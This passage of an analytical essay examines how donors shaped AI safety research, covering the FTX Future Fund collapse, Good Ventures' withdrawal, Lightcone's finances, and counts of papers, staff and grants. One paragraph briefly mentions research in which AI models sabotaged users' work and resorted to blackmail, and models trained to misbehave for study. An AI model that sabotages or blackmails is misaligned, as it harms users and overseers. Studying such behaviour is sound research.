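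SFF has every curve and weight from its past rounds, so it could measure how much each evaluator affects its grants by rerunning the allocation without that evaluator. If agent foundations lost most of its money when one or two particular evaluators were left out, the field would depend on them about as heavily as it once depended on a single donor.

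## What happened when large donors stopped paying

Researchers in this field have twice lost a large source of money since 2022. In November of that year, the FTX Future Fund collapsed because of a fraud unrelated to the research it supported. The collapse was a natural experiment because the research did not cause the loss, so a change in the research soon afterwards is more likely to be a result of it. In June 2024, Good Ventures left several areas of work, some of which Open Philanthropy had been funding on its behalf. That choice was deliberate and partly about the people who received the money, so it is a poorer experiment, but it shows more directly how a donor's preferences affect researchers.

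### Nine months of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the Future Fund's money, and three of his colleagues made major contributions. When the fund opened in February 2022, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could give away $1 billion, according to *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). Their interests included AI, pandemics, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, ran the fund with a team of three. The staff described their outlook as very similar to Open Philanthropy's.

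The Future Fund's small staff could not examine hundreds of projects closely, so they tried faster methods. An open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund paid for 69. The fund also gave regrantors their own budgets. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes a first group of 21, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. By April there were more than 100. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they wanted to start new projects. The fund kept the regrantors' names private and paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

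The table shows what the fund had given by June 2022, in millions of dollars.

| Method | Grants | Total | For AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | 5 | 7% |

Regrantors put five times as large a share of their money into AI as the staff did. The staff made only 25 grants, so one more large grant would have changed their share considerably. Still, only one of those 25 grants was for AI, compared with 60 of the regrantors' 168. This suggests that much of Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety because the regrantors cared about it. The fund had no separate category for macrostrategy, and the two closest categories, work on values and research that could improve the fund's choices, received about $4 million in total. Longview also received a grant that it could use partly for global priorities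 research.

Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Its publicly identifiable AI safety grants total $18.7 million, and one estimate puts the full amount at about $32 million. The higher figure looks closer to the truth, since the fund had awarded $20 million for AI by June, by its own count, and gave Redwood Research another $6.6 million in July. Open Philanthropy's public list shows about $73 million for AI safety that year, so the Future Fund was supplying nearly a third of the two funders' combined total.

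### What happened to the grantees

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2022), they wrote of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) noted that the fund had never disclosed an endowment. Grantees therefore could not check whether anyone had set money aside for them.

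Months later, some grantees had no funding, while others had money but feared having to repay it or doubted that they should keep it, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Under American bankruptcy law, administrators can often recover gifts that a company made while insolvent, even from people who knew nothing of the fraud, and use the money to repay creditors. These recoveries are known as clawbacks. Grantees who had already spent their grants could therefore end up worse off than if they had never received them.

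How well a grantee coped depended largely on its other sources of money. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had a grant from a separate Bankman-Fried foundation, which suspended the payments due in 2023 and 2024. Its editors told staff they would continue the work with other resources. Redwood had funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group, decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, settled with the bankruptcy estate for about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

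Lightcone Infrastructure had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and was in the red until about the third quarter. The FTX estate sued, and Lightcone eventually paid back around half of what it had received and spent a further 15 per cent on lawyers. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay the creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, but Jaan Tallinn and SFF's parent company provided the $1.7 million for the settlement, mostly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would withhold half of what SFF later recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, so SFF had to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone could receive its grants in full again.

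The lawsuit also hindered a plan for a new macrostrategy institute. After FHI closed in April 2024, Habryka wanted to create a successor in Berkeley, but Lightcone was poorly suited to host one while the estate was suing it. He hoped to resume the plan after the settlement and build the institute up slowly. This is the most specific evidence that the collapse delayed macrostrategy research, though the institute might not have opened even without the lawsuit.

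The collapse of FTX also damaged trust, which replacing the lost grants would not have repaired. Lightcone closed its shared offices for AI safety researchers in 2023, and *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes a Lightcone leader explaining why. Before FTX failed, the leader had already begun to doubt that expanding this community was good for the world, and the collapse greatly strengthened that doubt.

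Non-profits still think about the clawbacks when they consider new donors. In 2026 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pandemic detection project, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic employees would be safer in this respect, because the employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody would claw the donations back even if the AI industry collapsed.

### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered emergency grants of up to about $10,000. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to get funding. It could also count on less money, because shares in Meta, which made up much of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022.

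The three largest funders together gave about $123 million in 2022 and $79 million in 2023. FTX's estimated $32 million disappeared, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell by $27 million on the public list. SFF's giving rose by about $15 million, from $18 million to $33 million, but those figures cover all its causes. Open Philanthropy therefore accounted for nearly half of the lost money, and FTX for the rest. Part of Open Philanthropy's fall may reflect the dates on which it approved large grants. It was also short of staff. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety.

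Smaller funds could not fill the gap. Four new funds, including Lightspeed Grants and Manifund's regranting programme, expected to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in 2023, and some of that would probably have reached similar projects anyway. Lightspeed received about 600 applications. In July, John Wentworth wrote that alignment grantmakers, after years of having more money than good projects, now had more good projects than money. In September, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund estimated that the fund was short by $450,000 a month.

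The bar also rose because many more people became interested in AI safety once OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twenty days after the Future Fund's staff resigned. When more good applicants compete for the same budget, a fund has to reject more of them. The release probably attracted money too. Recorded grants for AI governance rose from $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023, despite the loss of FTX. A simple comparison of the field before and after November 2022 therefore combines the effects of FTX's collapse with those of the growing interest in AI safety.

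### Why Good Ventures left several areas

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, and would not enter new causes for the time being. Open Philanthropy had planned to give about $700 million in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is $35 million. This is close to the estimated total of FTX's AI safety grants, but Good Ventures also withdrew from other subjects, such as animal welfare. No focus area lost as much as a tenth of its funding.

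The announcement did not list the sub-causes, so outsiders had to piece them together. Open Philanthropy gave one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which its staff had wanted to take up as a new area. People in animal welfare named work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as shrimp. Habryka reported that Good Ventures would stop funding the rationalist community, a movement around the forum LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning and took up AI risk early. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker later confirmed that Good Ventures had left this area and said her team had therefore never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone.

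Macrostrategy seems to have lost some support as well. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now open to funding digital minds work and would consider a wider range of proposals in a few other areas, including conservative AI policy and macrostrategy. An evaluator in SFF's 2024 round thought that Open Philanthropy was rejecting most agent foundations work because of its quality, which would have happened whatever Good Ventures had decided.

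Good Ventures' stated reason was that so many subjects had "stretched us too thin". It said the decision did not reflect the value of the work and that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good. In a long public exchange with Habryka and others, Moskovitz said that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and that he had underestimated how much of them each new subject would use. He objected when readers reduced this to a fear of bad publicity.

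His reasons for ending his funding of the rationalists were more personal. He thought they welcomed people with fringe opinions too readily, and he did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He had first tried to exclude individual grants, but could not predict well enough which ones he would regret. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even though he thought that funding it might do good on balance. By contrast, he said that work on digital minds deserved support and that he hoped someone else would pay for it.

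Moskovitz had also considered having Good Ventures endow an independent body to choose the grants, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that people in San Francisco blamed him for a controversial district attorney because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported the man. Moskovitz had not voted for him. A donor who feels answerable for every later use of the money has a reason to take decisions back from advisers, and Moskovitz said that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave these decisions to it.

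Some evidence suggests that his advisers had a higher opinion of the work than he did. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it believed were doing valuable work in its priority areas and asked what had helped them. By its estimate, LessWrong had cost $46 for each weighted unit of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. The measure is crude, and Habryka published these figures while asking for donations. But the grantmaker who confirmed the withdrawal also thought that LessWrong had done a lot of good and that supporting Lightcone was reasonable for donors who shared its aims.

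The collapse of FTX also influenced Moskovitz. He said that when the Future Fund appeared, he felt other donors were arriving to share the load, and that after it vanished he became preoccupied with their absence. He also found that outsiders associated him with Bankman-Fried. His withdrawal was therefore partly a delayed effect of FTX's collapse, so the two are not independent tests of what happens when a large donor stops paying.

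### What happened after the withdrawal

The withdrawal from Lightcone began before the announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for projects other than LessWrong and exploratory work. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy also declined to fund Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to bring in donors besides Tallinn. If so, Open Philanthropy passed up a chance to help find other donors, and it later regretted how few there were. Moskovitz told Habryka that he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

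Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023. Habryka reckoned the following year that two of its three main funders had gone and that the FTX settlement would take half of what the third gave, which left a sixth of the old income:

$$\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had each given $1 million in 2023. In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for $3 million, and gifts over the next year roughly covered the $3.1 million it needed. Lighthaven, the conference venue it had built in a former Berkeley hotel, brought in about $3.2 million in 2025, nearly enough to cover its own costs. That winter Habryka said he would probably close the organisation if a new appeal raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised. SFF's grant list for its 2026 Main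 Round attributes about $3 million of Lightcone's $3.68 million to Moskovitz, who was funding Lightcone again, this time through SFF.

Lightcone kept LessWrong and Lighthaven running throughout, and built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. Losing its largest funders seems to have affected its staff time and sense of security more than the subject of its work. Habryka told Moskovitz in public that Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole were bad for the world, but he had already lost the money. People who still hoped for a grant had more reason to be careful. By Habryka's account, Good Ventures refused to fund projects that did almost any rationalist community building, even as a small part of their work, and nobody outside knew exactly what was ruled out. An unclear rule like this encourages people to avoid even work that might be allowed. Moskovitz accepted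 that his decisions were having a chilling effect, apparently on Open Philanthropy's own staff, and said that he had not intended it.

Other donors took up some of the abandoned subjects. Longview, Macroscopic and McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, jointly offered grants for research on digital minds in 2025. SFF gave more than $19 million in its 2024 round, up from the $5–15 million it had planned. Even so, the SFF evaluator estimated that groups Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to win a grant in that round.

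Open Philanthropy itself looked for other donors. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) explains that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending its founders wanted. Open Philanthropy would therefore have started looking eventually, but the withdrawals made the search more urgent. Macrostrategy was one of the fields that benefited. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that both Longview and Coefficient Giving were recommending the group to donors in their networks. Advisers can therefore keep a field funded after their main client loses interest, if they know other wealthy donors who want to support it.

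### Comparing the two losses

The FTX collapse is the better test of how much organisations depended on money, because grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their research, but it is a weak test of whether donors' priorities shape that research. The Future Fund's views were much like Open Philanthropy's, so a good AI safety group that lost Future Fund money could take the same proposal to Open Philanthropy, as Redwood's survival suggests. The fund had also existed for only nine months. Many of its grantees lost funding they had been promised, but few had yet built a research programme around it.

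Good Ventures withdrew from subjects that few other large donors wanted to fund, and grantees could not win the money back by writing better proposals. This is stronger evidence of a donor's influence on the agenda, because advisers who favoured some of the work could no longer pay for it. But the affected groups differed from the rest in the ways that had bothered Moskovitz, so if they did badly afterwards, their reputation with other people might be part of the reason.

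The timing of the Good Ventures announcement makes its effect on macrostrategy and agent foundations even harder to isolate. FHI closed two months before the announcement, after a hiring freeze that began in 2020, and MIRI's agent foundations researchers also left in 2024. Both fields would have looked weaker by the end of that year whatever Good Ventures had done.

The FTX records could support a much better study. When the fund collapsed, some grantees had been paid in full and others were still waiting for their money. The difference must often have depended on paperwork, such as how quickly a university signed a form. Comparing what the two groups did over the next three years would come close to the method Jacob and Lefgren used for medical research, and might show whether losing a grant changed a person's subject, career or neither. Clawbacks complicate the comparison, since the paid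 group might have had to return the money. A researcher could limit this problem by concentrating on small grants, which the estate had less reason to pursue. By June 2022 the fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000.

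## Money compared with papers, staff and new organisations

The losses of FTX and Good Ventures money each affected a limited set of grantees. Several people have counted papers, staff and organisations across the whole field to see whether research grows where donors put their money. Their counts all show that AI safety grew very quickly after 2022, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of that growth donors caused.

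### A genealogy of the field

The most ambitious attempt is a genealogy of AI safety that one researcher compiled in 2026. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an institute, a grant, an influential paper or a new law. Each entry has a date, a source and a rating of the compiler's confidence, and is assigned to one of 18 research directions. The events involve 129 people and organisations. Grants account for 79 of the events and total $763.6 million.

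To measure research separately, the compiler counted papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before a journal publishes it. A program searched titles and abstracts for phrases related to each of 23 topics. A paper can match several topics, so adding up the topic counts would count some papers more than once. The compiler therefore also ran a combined search that counts each safety paper once.

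The table compares some of these counts with how much the large known funders gave, in millions of dollars. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Human feedback here means training AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Interpretability papers | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
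| Human feedback papers | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Known giving | – | 123 | 79 | 215 | 566 |

The bottom row is rough, because more funders published figures in the later years. But the fall in 2023 was real, and the number of papers more than doubled that year and again in 2024. Growth in papers slowed in 2025, which could be a delayed effect of the fall two years earlier, since grants take time to turn into papers. But with so few years to compare, almost any theory can fit if the delay is chosen to suit it. The simplest explanation for the growth is that ChatGPT drew in thousands of researchers who had never depended on these donors.

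### Six events out of nine

The genealogy's best-known finding is that the group its compiler calls "foundations and strategy" fell from 67 per cent of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6 per cent between 2024 and mid-2026. The group includes macrostrategy, agent foundations, forecasting and research on how machines could learn human values.

The first of these periods has only nine events, of which six (67 per cent) are in foundations and strategy. The last has 82, not counting grants, of which five (6 per cent) are in that category. The genealogy therefore contains about as many foundations and strategy events for the last two and a half years as for the first nine years. The share fell because the compiler recorded far more events of other kinds.

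Some of that increase is real, and some comes from how the compiler collected the events. The compiler acknowledges this, explaining that the recent years came from repeated searches of official pages and announcements, while the early ones came largely from other people's histories. If macrostrategy and AI policy each had 50 noteworthy events in a period, a collector who found half of the policy events, because governments announce them, and a tenth of the macrostrategy events would record 25 and 5. Macrostrategy's share would then appear to be 17 per cent when it was really half. The 25 policy events in this example are close to the 26 governance events that the genealogy lists in its last period.

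The same problem affects its count of new organisations, which falls from a record 24 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. A new group of three people may go unnoticed for a year or two. The compiler also found many of the 2024 organisations in a survey of the field's growth, so the drop may only reflect where that survey stopped.

The paper counts are better evidence, and they help to show whether agent foundations shrank or the rest of the field merely outgrew it. *Whose Safety?* reports a fall in its share that growth alone could explain if the field had grown about 29-fold between 2020 and 2025. The genealogy's combined count grew 11-fold from 2021 to 2025, so papers would have had to rise from about 130 in 2020 to 351 in 2021 for the total growth to reach 29-fold. They rose by only a fifth the following year. The two studies searched for different things, so this is not proof, but the number of agent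 foundations papers probably fell too.

### Money before papers, or papers before money

The compiler also compared grants with papers for each topic and concluded that the two seldom go together. The compiler predicted each topic's number of papers by multiplying its grant money by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Interpretability had 37 times as many papers as predicted, while governance, agent foundations and research on supervising very capable AI systems had fewer than predicted.

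Interpretability's figure depends on its recorded grants of only $1.04 million. Grants of $38 million would have made it exactly average. The genealogy lists $304.5 million in giving by Open Philanthropy but itemises only $176.8 million, and the remaining $127.7 million could include more than enough interpretability grants to close the gap. The genealogy also excludes investments, such as the $50 million raised by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Including that alone would change interpretability from the most underfunded topic in the comparison to a slightly overfunded one.

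Still, a lot of interpretability research clearly happened without grants. AI companies did some of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 19 interpretability papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The genealogy's search found 206 for 2022 and 2023 alone, so most of the authors must have worked elsewhere, probably at universities. Companies also helped these researchers by giving away tools. In July 2024, for example, DeepMind released a large set of ready-made components for examining its open models, which saved academics the cost of training their own.

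The governance result is weaker than it looks. Recorded governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, which the compiler describes as a 46-fold increase. But those totals leave out a grant that the genealogy lists elsewhere. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to start a policy centre at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that grant adds $11 million a year, and governance funding then slightly more than doubles, from $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023. Some of the missing governance papers may also have been published outside arXiv, because policy institutes put many of their reports on their own websites.

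The gap between funding and papers in agent foundations is partly due to MIRI, which received general support and kept most of its new results private from 2018. The search also misses older papers that did not use the phrase "agent foundations", which is newer than the research.

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021, before papers on AI control multiplied. It could not have been steering researchers towards a control agenda, because nobody had written one down until Redwood did in about 2023. The genealogy lists the earlier grants under control because Redwood later became known for it, so the money was bound to appear before the papers. Open Philanthropy was backing a group of people who then found a topic. That is still an effect of funding, and perhaps a large one, since Delaney and colleagues found no control papers from the three companies.

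In evaluations, the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, specialist groups came before the recorded grants. They started work in 2022 and 2023, but the genealogy lists no grants for the topic before 2024. It lists $96.7 million from then on, of which $76 million comes from counting the budgets of public institutes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union as evaluations funding. Training on human feedback has no recorded grants, yet papers on it multiplied 71-fold in four years because companies found that it made chatbots better products.

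The yearly figures are too uncertain to answer detailed questions about timing. For SFF, the genealogy gives $42.3 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, a steep fall, while SFF's own chart shows a rise from $33 million to $41 million. The genealogy is even less reliable for the early years. It records almost no money before 2014, although James Martin was already funding FHI and Peter Thiel was giving to MIRI. It therefore cannot be used to test whether donors shaped macrostrategy and decision theory when those fields had the fewest other funders.

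The $160 million figure for the FTX Future Fund covers grants to all its causes, while the $18.7 million figure covers only its publicly identifiable AI safety grants. The compiler also mistakes the difference for a gap between what the fund pledged and what it paid out, and treats it as a warning about promises.

### Did governments overtake philanthropists?

The grants listed in the genealogy total $415 million from philanthropists, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund that AI companies support. These totals do not support the genealogy's claim that governments overtook philanthropists in about 2023. Governments had overtaken only Open Philanthropy's itemised grants.

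Later figures widen the gap. The genealogy itemises about $335 million from every kind of funder between 2024 and mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving's public lists show $409 million for 2025 alone, according to Manifund. That total exceeds all the government money in the genealogy since 2005, as does Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million. The compiler was working before Coefficient published the $351 million figure and warned that the totals for 2025 were missing. Without the largest donor's largest year, the comparison cannot show who was ahead.

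The claim is closest to true for announcements made in 2023. Britain promised £100 million (about $125 million) for the body that became its AI Security Institute, while Open Philanthropy and SFF together gave about $79 million that year. But the institute spends roughly £50 million a year, so the promise covered about two years, and the philanthropists still gave slightly more on a yearly basis.

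Some of the money counted under governments also came from donors. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation, and the British institute's Alignment Project gets some of its money from Schmidt Sciences and AI companies. Governments have still become an important second source. The British research agency ARIA alone has budgeted $74 million for work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. A researcher who disagrees with Coefficient has more places to apply than in 2016, though few of these programmes would pay for macrostrategy.

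### How many people work on AI safety

Papers are a poor measure of fields that publish little, so counting people is a useful check. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety that year, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, campaigning and other work. Its author estimated the 2022 figures at 300 and 100.

The author listed 119 organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made a self-described intuitive guess at the number of staff in each. Readers soon noticed that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Others thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and readers of the same post on another forum named organisations that it had missed. One reader pointed out that each new version had raised the estimates for earlier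 years, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent.

The growth rates have a more serious flaw, because the author gave each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. The post counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, for example, the year it was founded. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The post's model gives annual growth of 21 per cent for technical staff and about 30 per cent for other staff. Comparing the post's totals for 2022 and 2025 gives 26 per cent for technical staff, who go from 300 to 600, and 71 per cent for other staff, who go from 100 to 500. But this comparison overstates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the author had overlooked in 2022. The true rates probably lie in between.

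On a simple comparison, staff grew 2.75-fold from 2022 to 2025, while known giving grew 4.6-fold. Organisations may have raised pay or bought more computing power, or much of the 2025 money may just have been for later years. These figures don't show whether donors drew people away from other work or funded people who would have joined the field anyway.

Dividing the count of safety papers by the staff estimate gives 1.4 papers for each full-time technical researcher in 2022 and more than six in 2025. Few people write six papers a year, even with help from AI, and most papers have several authors. Most of the new papers must therefore have come from people outside the estimate, such as professors and doctoral students who work on safety among other things. Donors could have influenced these people through small grants and conferences, but did not pay most of their salaries.

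### Research that companies pay for

AI companies employ many safety researchers who have never needed a grant, but refuse to say how many. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a firm that collects business data, to search staff profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic said its figure of 119 was much too low because people across the company work on safety. However, the count was broad in some ways, since it included temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for rewards.

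The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed a cost of $300,000 per person for 2016. At that rate, these 373 people would cost $112 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient gave to technical safety, security and training in 2025. The real cost is probably far higher, because pay has risen since 2016 and the estimate leaves out the computers they use.

AI companies have more influence on safety research than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. The study divided each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so a company did not get full credit for a paper with one employee among many authors. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind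 each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Students are likely to start from widely cited papers when choosing a topic, so companies may now guide the research agenda more than most grantmakers do. However, the study leaves out non-profits such as Redwood and METR, so it cannot compare companies with the groups that donors support most heavily.

Companies also have their own research preferences. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers from the three leading companies and found that 39 per cent were about human feedback and 24 per cent about interpretability. They then asked which topics would improve a company's reputation, help it to meet regulations or make its products more useful. They named three topics that companies had little reason to take up and that might progress slowly without outside money. These were the risks of many AI systems interacting,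 designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

The third prediction held only briefly. Anthropic published tests of whether its models could sabotage their users' work that October, and in June 2025 it published experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail. The genealogy counts both as research on model organisms. A donor who had funded the topic because companies would neglect it would soon have been funding the same kind of research that one of the richest of them was doing. So a gap in company research is a weak guide to where a grant will have the largest counterfactual effect, at least where the work needs only a language model and a few months.

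Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with topics such as misinformation, persuasion, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. They blame commercial incentives and the companies' refusal to share data about how people use their products. Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, since the university share was hardly higher, but academics may have been unable to do the work without that data. Three foundations with no large role in AI safety funding, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, paid for the study.

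### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

None of these counts shows what a particular researcher would have done without the money. Economists have come closer, and the best example is Myers's work on the US National Institutes of Health. He compared grant winners with equally good applicants who were turned down, which shows what a grant did after scientists had applied. He also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply at all to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change subject.

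As Myers explains it, the reasoning relies on how much money each competition offered, how close its subject was to a scientist's earlier work, and whether she entered. If a competition offers $3 million and attracts ten equally good applicants, each can expect $300,000 on average. If a second competition on a less familiar subject has the same budget, but scientists enter only when there are five applicants or fewer, they require an expected award of at least $600,000. The extra $300,000 is how much more they must be offered to work on the less familiar subject. The real model is more complicated, because each scientist has to guess who else will enter.

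In an early version of the paper, Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he describes as a small change, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year.

Most AI safety grants are small compared with these sums. Open Philanthropy's median was about $257,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's average was $37,000. If getting computer scientists and philosophers to change subject cost as much as it does for medical researchers, grants of this size would almost never persuade an established scientist to switch. They would go mainly to people who already wanted to do the work or were too early in their careers to have a subject. The true cost is probably lower, but nobody has measured it. The small size of the grants is a reason to think that donors have had more effect by choosing among people already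 willing to do the work than by persuading others to take it up.

### What a convincing study would need

A good study would follow Jacob and Lefgren in comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, using a funder that scores its applicants and stops when the money runs out. It would need to record whether people stayed in AI safety, how far their papers had moved from their earlier subjects, and whether the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

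It would also need enough people. Suppose that half of the losers are still in the field after three years, and that a grant raises the proportion to 70 per cent. By the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm), the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,0.7\times0.3+0.5\times0.5\,]}{(0.7-0.5)^2}\approx 90$$

Detecting an increase to only 60 per cent would need about 380 in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants in 2022 and early 2023 and rejected a similar number of screened applications. Taking the quarter or so on each side closest to the funding cutoff would give roughly 90 per group, which might be enough to detect the larger effect. The fund has closed, but if its managers kept their scores, someone could do this study now.

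Comparing funded and rejected applicants would be harder at the larger funders. According to Manifund, Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research instead of through applications, so most of its grants have no rejected applicants to compare with the recipients. Rejected applicants elsewhere are also becoming less useful for comparison, because Lightcone Commons takes in applications from several other platforms and may fund people those platforms rejected. A study would then find a small effect for any single funder even if the donors as a group mattered a great deal. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the two groups more alike, but the rejected applicants could still get money elsewhere.

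Agent foundations and macrostrategy have too few grants for a statistical comparison. SFF's 2026 Main Round had five recipients who worked largely on agent foundations or decision theory, and the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund had eight winners. Even ten years of such rounds would produce too few borderline cases. Evidence of how donors shaped these subjects therefore has to come from the histories of particular people and institutes.

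Comparing successful and rejected applicants would also miss any influence the funder had before its decision, since both groups may have changed their plans to suit it. To measure that influence, a study would have to compare topics instead of people. Open Philanthropy's call in early 2025 named 21 areas of technical research. A researcher could choose similar areas that the call left out, check that the number of papers in both sets had been growing at the same rate before 2025, and see whether the named areas grew faster afterwards. The funder may have picked areas that its staff expected to grow anyway, so the fairest comparison would be with areas that the staff seriously considered and dropped at the last moment, which only Coefficient could identify.

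## What researchers, sociologists and critics report

Macrostrategy and agent foundations have too few grants for statistical analysis, but the people who do the research can describe how money affected it. Sociologists have interviewed some of them and studied their writing. Critics have used similar material to argue that a few rich people captured the study of AI's dangers. Interviews can reveal reasons and fears that don't appear in grant lists, but interviewees can only guess what they would have studied with a different funder.

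### What interviewees said about money and expertise

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compared how effective altruists support the treatment of tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. For AI safety, they used 46 interviews that Taillandier had conducted for a political history of transhumanism, and added 15 more on AI safety for the paper. The 46 interviews were with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, and took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021. Because they were collected for that history, they are not a representative sample of AI safety researchers.

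In tropical medicine, the effective altruists mostly paid to deliver treatments that already existed, and had little to do with the scientists. In AI safety, they thought the expertise was missing and set out to create it, at universities such as Berkeley and Oxford and at small organisations such as MIRI. The three sociologists describe this as an ambition to direct the production of knowledge and redefine who counts as an expert.

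Their main example is Holden Karnofsky. In 2011 he told MIRI that his own intuitions mattered little because he knew so little about AI research, and that few of the people who should know more than he did had endorsed its mission. After changing his mind about AI, he wrote in 2016 that nobody had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He had gone from deferring to the experts to deciding who they were. But his organisation still listened to outsiders, as its review of MIRI that year showed.

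Two interviewees described how they chose their subjects. A graduate student in computer science at first rejected the case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics and the moral value of future people. A computer science professor thought that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding", and he had students to support. His comment is the study's clearest evidence of financial pressure. It supports the critics' premise that money steers academics, but not their view of which funders had that power, because the pressure came from ordinary funders and kept him out of AI safety.

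Taillandier and colleagues are less reliable on grant amounts. They say Open Philanthropy had given $211 million to a single Berkeley centre by 2023. This is almost certainly a mistake, since it would be 63 per cent of all the AI safety grants on Open Philanthropy's public list up to the end of 2024.

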